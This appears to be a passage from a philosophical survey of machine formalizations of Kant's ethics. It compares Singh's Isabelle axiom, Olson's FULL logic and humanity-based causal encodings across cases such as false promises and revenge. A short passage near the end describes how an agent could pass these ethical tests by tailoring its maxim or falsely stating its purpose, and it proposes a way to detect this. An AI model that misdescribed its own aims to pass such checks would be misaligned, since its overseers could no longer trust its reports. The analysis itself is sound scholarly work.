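Machine:    consented ∧ ¬tookMedicine                      ⇒  notify
Patient 1:  tookMedicine ∧ wantsPrivileges                 ⇒  usePrivileges
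Patient 2:  ¬consented ∧ ¬tookMedicine ∧ wantsPrivileges   ⇒  usePrivileges
```

The last two lines are the plans a rational patient who knows the policy could have. Reporting him would stop him using his privileges, so the machine's action conflicts with the action in both plans. But the machine's reasons can't be true at the same time as the reasons in either plan, because one plan requires that he took the medicine and the other that he never consented. The machine therefore respects his autonomy. If it reported every refusal regardless of consent, it would interfere with the plan of a patient who hadn't consented.

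Consent in this system changes what the patient can be planning. Someone who has agreed to lose a privilege under certain conditions can't rationally plan to use it under those conditions. This is neater than adding consent to a list of exceptions, but someone still has to decide whether the consent was real. Hooker and Kim suggest that staff discuss the matter with patients instead of handing them papers to sign, and make sure that they have realistic alternatives.

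Dora's operation passes this test. Any plan of hers that requires two kidneys must now include the condition that she hasn't agreed to give one away, so it can't conflict with the surgeon's plan to operate on consenting donors. The surgeon's private goals don't matter, and neither do Bob's when he gives Alice flowers, since the gift doesn't stop her from doing anything. The principle therefore can't condemn using people in ways that don't interfere with their plans, which is the kind of use Lindner and Bentzen meant their flowers example to illustrate.

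Alice's loan is a harder case because the principle protects only ethical plans. Keeping her money interferes with her plan to gamble it, but for Kim and colleagues a plan that fails to maximize utility isn't ethical. Bob may therefore frustrate her plan without violating her autonomy, unless she can rationally believe that gambling would do as much good as paying her rent. The lie may still fail the generalization principle. But a principle of autonomy that protects people's choices only when they choose what is best protects much less than most people mean by the word, and less than Kleingeld's consent condition does.

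The restriction to ethical plans solves a problem that Lindner and Bentzen had with self-defence. They require Ann to aim at her attacker's good. On Hooker's account she may simply stop him, because an unethical plan has no coherent reasons behind it and so isn't an exercise of agency. The force must be minimal and prevent only the unethical act. Anything more needs what Hooker calls implied consent. A householder can tie up a burglar who is wrecking his house if he has to believe that the burglar would do the same to him with the roles reversed. Kleingeld's definition doesn't allow this, since the burglar hasn't actually agreed to anything.

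This work does not amount to a working program. Kim and colleagues borrow the notation of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, without defining rules of inference or a formal semantics, so a solver could not run the formulas as they stand. They want to use machine learning for the facts, such as how drivers behave, and the formulas for the ethics. In the 2018 version, people still identify the plans and judge what it is rational to believe. Hooker and Kim suggest that a toy world in which every agent's plans are precisely defined would be a step towards automation.

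### McDonald's objection

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that the three principles are no substitute for the formula of humanity. The autonomy principle is too strict. Suppose two guests at a party both want the last slice of brie, and one gets there first. Their plans conflict, yet the faster guest has done nothing wrong. A defender could reply that each guest plans to take the slice if he is first to the plate. Two people can't both be first, so both reasons can't apply at once and the conflict disappears. The reply works, but it makes the verdict depend on the wording of the plan.

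McDonald thinks the principles also permit too much, because people can plan or agree to their own mistreatment. In one case, buyers of self-driving cars accept a contract under which the car locks them in unless they are about to do whatever most benefits others. In the other, everyone agrees that a car facing an unavoidable crash may swerve into a smaller number of pedestrians to save its passengers. In his view, the formula of humanity condemns both arrangements because they treat people merely as means.

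His argument about the locked car is stronger. Kleingeld's consent condition supports it, since Kant held that servants can withdraw their consent and leave, and a driver who wants to get out has presumably withdrawn hers. The case of the swerving car is less clear. Hitting the pedestrians doesn't help the passengers, who would be safer if the road were empty. Under Reading 1, the pedestrians are in the same position as the lone person at the trolley lever, and the car doesn't use them. The agreement may well be wrong, but mere use is an odd explanation of why.

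McDonald mainly objects that no formula can be applied without ethical insight. A program would have to recognize persons, and philosophers disagree about what a person is. It would also have to distinguish using someone from merely using them. McDonald doubts that anyone can cleanly separate facts from values here. Kim and colleagues rely on such a separation when they assign the facts to neural networks and the values to logic.

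This objection locates the difficulty correctly. Lindner and Bentzen's program, which McDonald doesn't discuss, needs no insight of its own, but only because the modeller's entries already contain it. The consent condition adds another entry of the same kind. Whether Dora's agreement is genuine depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as pressure.

McDonald's argument is weaker as a claim about what machines can do. McDonald wrote in 2022 that existing systems could not judge what is rational to believe or imagine a world where everyone acts on the same plan. Language models now do both routinely, but how reliably they judge consent is a separate question that experiments could settle.

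Kim, Hooker and Donaldson don't seem to have answered McDonald in print. Hooker and Kim's 2018 paper contains part of an answer, since they treat the human programmer as the agent and ask only which rules a person may ethically put into a machine. The insight could then be the programmer's, though this suits a medicine reminder with one rule better than a car that meets situations nobody anticipated. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, defends Kantian alignment for machines that aren't moral agents, but works from the formula of universal law.

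### Respect without a formula

Wright (2023) wants AI systems to respect people in Kant's sense. *Humanity Compatible* starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want while remaining uncertain about it. Russell favours modelling what people want as preferences over whole future lives. Wright argues that machines should instead model people as autonomous agents, who can act for moral reasons and can also fail to do what they know they should.

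Wright gives the example of a patient who refuses a treatment that would be good for her overall because she fears the pain. A machine that serves preferences might conclude that she really wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into it. If she has strong preferences against manipulation, it would at best handle her like a child who won't take her medicine. A Kantian machine would assume that she wants to be happy and needs the treatment for that, but not that she has chosen it. It would first respect her refusal, then help her with her fear.

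The patient's case has the same structure as Alice's loan. If a robot treats her by force, the treatment is bad for her, but her recovery is good for her and is the robot's goal. Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits the forced treatment, as it permits a man to have his own leg amputated, but the illustrative consent condition forbids it. Wright, however, gives no formal definitions and doesn't explain how a machine would tell what a person has willed from what she merely prefers, which an encoder would need to know.

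A more recent approach is to write principles in ordinary English and leave their interpretation to whoever or whatever applies them. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution of this kind for a "deontological agent". Its seventh article bans using anyone merely as a means to advance other people's welfare, and declares each person's body, labour and agency inviolable without consent. Dora's operation clearly satisfies it. Alice's loan is less clear, because Bob uses her for her own welfare and not for anyone else's, so the verdict depends on whether taking her rent money by a trick violates her agency. With a causal model, somebody would have to enter an answer before the program ran, whereas whoever or whatever applies the constitution has to decide while applying it and might not record how.

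## Comparison with mechanized tests of universal law

A program can test the formula of universal law without a list of the people an action affects. It takes a maxim, assumes that everyone acts on it, and looks for a contradiction between that assumption and the agent's plan. Lindner and Bentzen still called formalizing this formula an open problem in 2018. Singh published a formalization in 2022 and Olson published another in 2026, and both had to decide what counts as a contradiction.

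Olson distinguishes three interpretations. On the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if the act becomes impossible once everyone does it, as false promising would if nobody accepted promises any more. This doesn't work for killing, which depends on no social practice and remains possible however many people do it. On the teleological interpretation, a maxim fails if universalizing it conflicts with purposes that rational beings have by nature, so someone first has to specify those purposes. On the practical interpretation, which Korsgaard defends in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. Singh gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If all mothers did this, she might not have survived her own infancy. Both programs use the practical interpretation.

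### Powers's three options

Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways a machine could apply the universal law test. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, match each to a kind of logic.

The simplest test checks only for consistency. The program uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to deduce from the facts whether a maxim is forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, worried that such a test might be empty, because it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. "I will borrow money on a false promise" is not contradictory by itself. It leads to a contradiction only when combined with a rule about how lenders react to broken promises, and Powers suggested "buttressing" the test with such rules.

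These rules usually have exceptions, which leads to the second option, commonsense reasoning in a logic where a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. McDonald recounts one of Powers's examples, Kant's argument against suicide, which relies on the principle that self-love exists to further life. The principle may hold in general, but even Kant might allow someone to die for people he loves.

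The third option treats a person's maxims as a system. The program checks whether a new maxim fits with the others, much as someone revises their beliefs in light of new information. Dyoub and colleagues say it is unclear how a machine would carry out such an update.

### Singh's axiom in Isabelle

Singh adds the formula of universal law as an axiom to dyadic deontic logic, in which every obligation holds relative to a context. A maxim has three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. Formulas are true or false at worlds, which are possible states of affairs. Slightly simplified, the definitions are:

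```
s wills M:          C → A(s)                              in every world
M is effective:     (s wills M) if and only if G          in every world
M fails the test:   if everyone wills M, M isn't effective   in every world
Axiom:              if M is well formed and fails the test, M is prohibited for s
```

The axiom and its definitions take about 100 lines of code in Isabelle, which already had an implementation of the base logic. Nitpick, a tool that searches for counterexamples, showed that the axiom doesn't follow from the base logic alone and that adding it leaves the logic consistent.

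Kroy's version failed most of the eight tests, which check for properties that Singh thinks any formalization of Kant should have. One test requires that an obligation to do two things amount to an obligation to do each. The base logic passes none of the tests, and Singh's version passes all eight. Singh used the tests to guide development, so that version was partly designed to pass them.

Singh also tries the system on two disputes about lying. The first concerns jokes, which can be false but seem harmless. Universal lying would defeat a liar's goal, because it requires somebody to believe the falsehood, but it wouldn't defeat a joker's. The second is the murderer at the door, who asks where his victim is hiding. Singh follows Korsgaard's solution, in which the murderer conceals his plans, so the person who answers is lying to a liar. (If the murderer announces his intentions, Korsgaard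 thinks the right response is to refuse to answer.) Lindner and Bentzen's rule would treat this lie like self-defence. The lie saves the victim but is bad for the murderer, so whoever tells it must also aim at something good for the murderer.

There is a problem with the phrase "well formed". Singh introduced the condition to exclude maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Without it, the axiom is inconsistent. The printed definition is:

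```
M is well formed:   ¬(C → G)  and  ¬(C → A(s))            in every world
```

The formula ¬(C → G) is true only where C is true and G is false. Under a literal reading of the definition, a maxim is well formed only if, in every world, the circumstances hold, the agent doesn't act and the goal isn't achieved. The agent then never wills the maxim, so "everyone wills M" is false in every world and the conditional in the test is vacuously true. Every well-formed maxim therefore fails the test, including "when I am thirsty, I will drink water to quench my thirst", if that maxim meets the definition.

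The published proof that lying is prohibited supports this reading. It uses the maxim's three-part form and the assumptions that the maxim is well formed and that the circumstances hold, but not the assumption that the maxim is a lie or the one about trust. The same steps would therefore prove that the joke is prohibited. Singh's other proof concludes that the joke is permissible, so its assumptions are presumably inconsistent with the axiom, and anything follows from inconsistent assumptions.

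The definition was probably meant to require only that the circumstances don't guarantee the act or the goal, meaning that in some world the circumstances hold without it. The change is small, but Singh's consistency check and all eight tests would have to be run again.

### The false promise in FULL

Olson's logic is called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It has no slot for circumstances, so a maxim consists of an act and a purpose. Five of its rules matter here:

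| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| R2 | Whoever wills something doesn't will its opposite. |
| R3 | Whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it. |
| R4′ | Whoever wills anything is alive. |
| R5 | Acting for a purpose includes doing the act and willing the purpose. |
| R6 | If someone acts for a purpose, the act causes that purpose. |

Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay her. FULL turns her maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. Names that appear in the purpose become "every", and names that appear only in the act become "some":

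```
Maxim:          For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )
Universal law:  every agent a who wills HasTravelMoney(a)
                makes a false promise to some agent b
```

The modeller supplies three facts. Somebody besides Karli wants travel money. A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it. And people believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. The program then supposes that Karli wills both the universal law and her own maxim:

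1. In the world she wills, the other person who wants travel money makes a false promise.
2. So nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. So Karli's false promise doesn't cause her to have travel money, and by R3 she wills this too.
4. By R6, acting on her maxim implies that her false promise does cause her to have travel money, so she wills that as well.
5. This contradicts R2, and the maxim is impermissible.

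The proof is valid, but it doesn't need the universal law. By R5, acting on Karli's maxim includes making the false promise. By the third fact, one false promise is enough to stop everyone believing promises, so hers is enough. Steps 2 to 5 then follow from her maxim alone.

The third fact is also too strong, because people break promises every day and others go on lending. If the modeller records even one false promise by anyone, no promise can get anyone travel money. A borrower who intends to repay would then also will a contradiction, and FULL would forbid honest borrowing.

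Olson acknowledges that the practice of promising survives occasional broken promises and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If the third fact required only that people keep most of their promises, Karli's lie would make no difference by itself, and the proof would need the universal law after all. The modeller would also have to replace the first fact with the claim that many people want travel money.

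### Murder and revenge

The proof in the murder case does use the universal law. Karli kills Jan, a rival candidate, "in order to be hired over them and securely possess this job". Jan and the job both appear in the purpose, so the universal law is that all people murder everyone they want to be hired over. Somebody wants to be hired over Karli, so in the world she wills, somebody murders her. Murdering a rival secures a job only for someone who isn't murdered herself, so her act no longer brings about her purpose.

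The proof also needs both halves of Karli's purpose, which are to be hired over Jan and to possess the job securely. Suppose she wants only to be hired over Jan and doesn't think about keeping the job. The modeller would then have to claim that murder gets a candidate hired only if nobody ever murders her, which is false because she could be hired on Monday and murdered on Friday. Suppose instead that she wants only to possess the job securely. Jan's name then appears only in the act, so the law is that everyone who wants a job murders somebody. The victim needn't be Karli, so the proof fails. Yet "I will murder Jan to get the job" is at least as natural a way to state her maxim as Olson's.

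Revenge has no job to secure. Ann shoots Carl because she wants him dead:

```
Maxim:          For( Does(ann, murder(carl)), Dead(carl) )
Universal law:  every agent a who wills Dead(b), for any agent b, murders b
```

If everyone acted on Ann's maxim, her shot would still kill Carl, so the maxim doesn't defeat itself. To condemn her, the modeller has to add that somebody wants Ann dead. Somebody then murders her in the world she wills, which contradicts R4′, by which anyone who wills something is alive. Olson makes a similar assumption about Karli, on the grounds that she can never be certain nobody else is after the same job. But if Carl was friendless and everyone loves Ann, a modeller could reasonably leave out the assumption that somebody wants her dead, and FULL would permit the killing.

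The verdict would be weak even with that fact. For Olson, a contradiction in conception occurs when the act stops causing the purpose, and it yields a strict duty. A contradiction in the will occurs when the maxim conflicts with something that willing requires, such as being alive, and it yields only a duty to refrain "sometimes, and to some extent". Ann's contradiction is of the second kind, so FULL would require her to refrain from revenge killings only sometimes.

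Kleingeld (2018), in *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, describes an old problem for Kantians. She explains that the universal-law test seems unable to show that killing for convenience is always wrong, because such maxims produce only a contradiction in the will. She notes that Kantian ethicists have responded by playing down the formula of universal law in cases of murder or by adding other principles.

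Stating the purpose more broadly sometimes helps. *Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* discusses someone who kills harmful people. If the aim is to stop them doing harm, killing them still works when everybody does it. But if the further aim is to make people happier, killing them no longer works, because everyone would live in fear. This may well be the right way to describe that killer, but Ann isn't trying to make anyone happier.

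### Refusing to help

The last of Olson's three proofs concerns a maxim of never helping others in order to have time for leisure. Everybody wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But everybody needs help to stay alive, at least as an infant or when ill. Karli therefore wills a world in which she isn't alive, which contradicts R4′.

This condemns only the most extreme refusal. A man who saves lives but otherwise never helps anyone can will that everybody do the same, since he would still get the help he needs to survive. Kant's prosperous man could adopt that policy and keep nearly all his leisure.

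Olson then derives a positive duty from the proof, which the paper glosses as a duty to help somebody. The formula actually contains more:

```
Obligatory( For( Karli helps some agent, LeisureTime(karli) ) )
```

Under FULL, Karli must help somebody *in order to have leisure*, which is surely an artefact. FULL defines a maxim as obligatory if the maxim with the opposite act and the same purpose is impermissible, so her duty keeps the purpose that made her refusal selfish. Because helping usually takes time, a modeller may want to record that it never causes leisure. By R6, acting on the obligatory maxim would then be contradictory, and FULL would both require and forbid it.

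The same thing happens with maxims that have nothing to do with morality. Neither watering a plastic plant nor leaving it dry will make it grow. Anyone who waters it for that purpose wills that watering causes growth, which contradicts the facts, so FULL forbids it. FULL also forbids leaving the plant dry for that purpose, which makes watering it obligatory. R6 makes every futile plan impermissible, even if nothing else is wrong with it.

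### The generalization principle

Kim and colleagues also test universalization, with the first of their three principles. An agent's plan is that reasons C justify action A. The plan passes if the agent can rationally believe that it is possible for everyone to adopt it while her reasons still apply and she still acts:

```
◇a P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒x A(x))  ∧  C(a)  ∧  A(a) )
```

In one example, a thief steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with taking it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security, and he could no longer get away with it. Similarly, it is wrong for an ambulance driver to use the siren on every trip merely to arrive sooner, because if every ambulance driver did so, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens.

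The theft fails because getting away with it is one of the thief's reasons. If he doesn't care about being caught, it is much less clear that the theft fails, because he might still be able to grab a watch while everyone else was grabbing them. Revenge passes more easily, since Ann can hate Carl and shoot him in a world where everyone shoots the people they hate. As McDonald points out, refusing to help passes too, because a world of selfish people is possible. Kim and colleagues test whether such a world can exist, not whether anyone could rationally will it.

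Their system can still forbid Ann's act, because the autonomy principle forbids murder as interference with the victim's plans. It therefore already combines two Kantian tests, one of which forbids a killing that the other would not.

### The wording of the maxim

Some harmless maxims fail universalization. Suppose Ann swims at six in the morning to have the pool to herself. If everyone who wanted an empty pool came at six, it would be full. Her plan works only because other people sleep late, much as Karli's works only because other people keep their promises. But nobody thinks Ann is doing anything wrong.

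In FULL, the verdict on the early swimmer depends on how the modeller writes the same act. If he writes it as swimEarly, the law is that everyone who wants an empty pool swims early, and the maxim is forbidden. If he writes it as swimAt(six), the name "six" appears only in the act, so it becomes "some time". The law is then that everyone who wants an empty pool swims at some time, and the program finds no contradiction.

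Singh mentions a harmless maxim that critics of Kant have used, in which the circumstance is being a man, the act is marrying another man, and the goal is to share a life with him. Critics worry that it fails the universal law test, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians often reply that the maxim is badly stated and should begin "When I love a man", because people generally marry for love. That seems right, but correcting the maxim this way takes knowledge of what marriage is for, which the program doesn't have.

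The opposite error is tailoring, in which a bad maxim passes because someone has made it too specific. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." Few people are called John Doe, so lenders would hardly notice if they all lied. Singh sees that the name isn't morally relevant but has no definition of relevance that would exclude it. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims, partly to prevent tailoring. Kim and colleagues require the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the act, so a thief's plan has to mention an item in a shop rather than a watch.

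But leaving out circumstances doesn't prevent tailoring through the act. Olson concedes that a killing might pass if it is described as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but leaves out what matters. In the murder proof, everyone who wants a job would then destroy some cells, which they could do by scrubbing a kitchen floor. Nobody would need to murder Karli, so the contradiction would disappear.

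Sanwoolu (2025) hopes that language models can choose suitable descriptions, because the attention mechanism in transformers, the neural networks they are built on, weighs which parts of a text matter in context. This would stand in for what Kant called judgement. In a small trial, Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked for the maxim. Gemini's maxim was to bake in an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, and it classed Harry's action as unethical. When Sanwoolu asked for other maxims, Gemini suggested using whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency, and gave objections to that one too. A maxim about making bread with the oven one owns would probably have passed. The trial used a 2024 model, and current ones may do better, but any model would have to pick one of many true descriptions of Harry's baking before it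 could apply the test.

### Case by case

The table compares FULL with Lindner and Bentzen's permissibility rule on Reading 1. "Published" marks a verdict that the researchers themselves state. "Derived" marks one that follows from their definitions once someone writes the case in their notation.

| Case | Universal law (FULL) | Humanity (Reading 1) |
|---|---|---|
| False promise to get money | forbidden (published) | forbidden (published) |
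| Killing in revenge | forbidden only if somebody wants the killer dead (derived) | forbidden (derived) |
| Flowers for Alice to please Celia | permitted (derived) | forbidden (published) |
| Taxi ride | permitted, unless taxis would run out (derived) | permitted if the passenger also aims at the driver's earnings (published) |
| Suicide | forbidden (derived) | forbidden, with death as the goal (published) |
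| Refusing to help | forbidden (published) | permitted by the rule, ruled out by the meritorious principle (published) |
| Neglecting one's talents | permitted, unless survival depends on other people's skills (derived) | no satisfactory verdict (published); permitted (derived) |
| Pushing a man off the footbridge | permitted (derived) | forbidden if the collision is recorded as the harm (derived) |

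The suicide verdict comes from R4′ and doesn't use the universal law. Acting on the maxim includes killing oneself, which implies that the man isn't alive, but willing something implies that he is. The same contradiction arises for the soldier who covers a grenade, so FULL forbids his sacrifice too. FULL can't represent when something is true. If it could, a man could consistently be alive when he decides and dead afterwards, and FULL would permit both acts. Ann's revenge would also become permissible, since somebody could murder her after she had killed Carl.

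In the footbridge case, the heavy man appears only in the act, so when the maxim is universalized, everyone who wants five people to live pushes somebody off a bridge. Each push still works, so FULL permits it. But a modeller could add that heavy people would learn to stay off footbridges. The push would then fail as the false promise does, and FULL would forbid it. That assumption is at least as plausible as the claim that a single broken promise ends all trust. FULL would likewise forbid the taxi ride if the modeller added that there aren't enough taxis for everyone who wants to cross town.

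FULL permits Bob's flowers because everyone could give flowers to please a third person, and Alice's place in his plan doesn't affect the verdict. The reasons for its other verdicts don't involve the victim either. FULL condemns the false promise because lying would stop working, and the murder because the murderer would not be safe. It is hard to believe that killing Jan is wrong for that reason. Lindner and Bentzen's rule comes closer, since it condemns the murder because Karli's goal does Jan no good.

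### Different errors

Errors in universalization come from the wording of the maxim and from claims about what would happen if everyone acted on it, whereas errors in the humanity encodings come from the list of people affected, the list of goals and the way the modeller draws the causes. Renaming the murder "destroying a collection of cells" doesn't change the verdict of Lindner and Bentzen's program, because variable names don't affect it and the model still includes Jan's death as bad for her. Conversely, FULL gives the same verdict on the false promise whether or not anyone records that the loan is bad for Jan.

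False background facts are probably the easiest errors to find, because they are general statements that anyone can compare with the world, such as "people believe promises only if nobody breaks them". A proof also shows which premises it used, so a reader can see that Singh's proof about lying never mentions lying. Claims about what everyone would do are harder to check, because nobody has seen a world in which all job candidates murder their rivals. But these claims are at least about behaviour, and economists and lawyers often make rough predictions of this kind.

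A bad description is much harder to find, because every statement in it may be true. A missing entry in a causal model is also much harder to find. If nobody records that driving is work for the taxi driver, for example, the file still looks complete. A padded goal is the hardest to find.

An agent that describes its own case could exploit a universal law test by tailoring its maxim, or a humanity test by padding its list of goals. One can test for tailoring by changing the suspect detail and seeing whether the agent changes its plan. For example, if John Doe would still lie under another name, the name doesn't belong in his maxim.

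A single false claim about the agent's purpose can make both tests permit a wrong act. Suppose Bob borrows from Alice on a false promise and falsely says that his only aim is to cure a rare disease she has. Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits the loan because the goal is good for her. FULL also permits it if it includes the more realistic assumption that trust survives as long as people keep most of their promises. Very few people are trying to cure this disease, so most promises would still be kept even if all of them lied to lenders.

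Even so, running both tests would catch more than either alone. If Bob's aim were something many people want, such as a cure for a common disease, FULL could forbid the loan that the humanity rule permits. The humanity rule would forbid Ann's revenge when FULL doesn't. McDonald recommends a similar combination, arguing that the generalization principle needs the formula of humanity alongside it. But a program that forbids whatever either test forbids would also forbid the early swim, the flowers and the soldier's sacrifice.

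The two tests would also give different results for helping. The only positive duty Olson derives is that Karli must help somebody in order to have leisure. By R6, her help must then cause her leisure. If the modeller records that being helped affects the other person, Karli uses that person as a means to her own free time, just as Bob uses Alice to please Celia. None of her goals benefits the person she helps, so Lindner and Bentzen's rule forbids what FULL requires. Removing the purpose from the duty would end this conflict, but the humanity rule can't be used to assess her action without that purpose.
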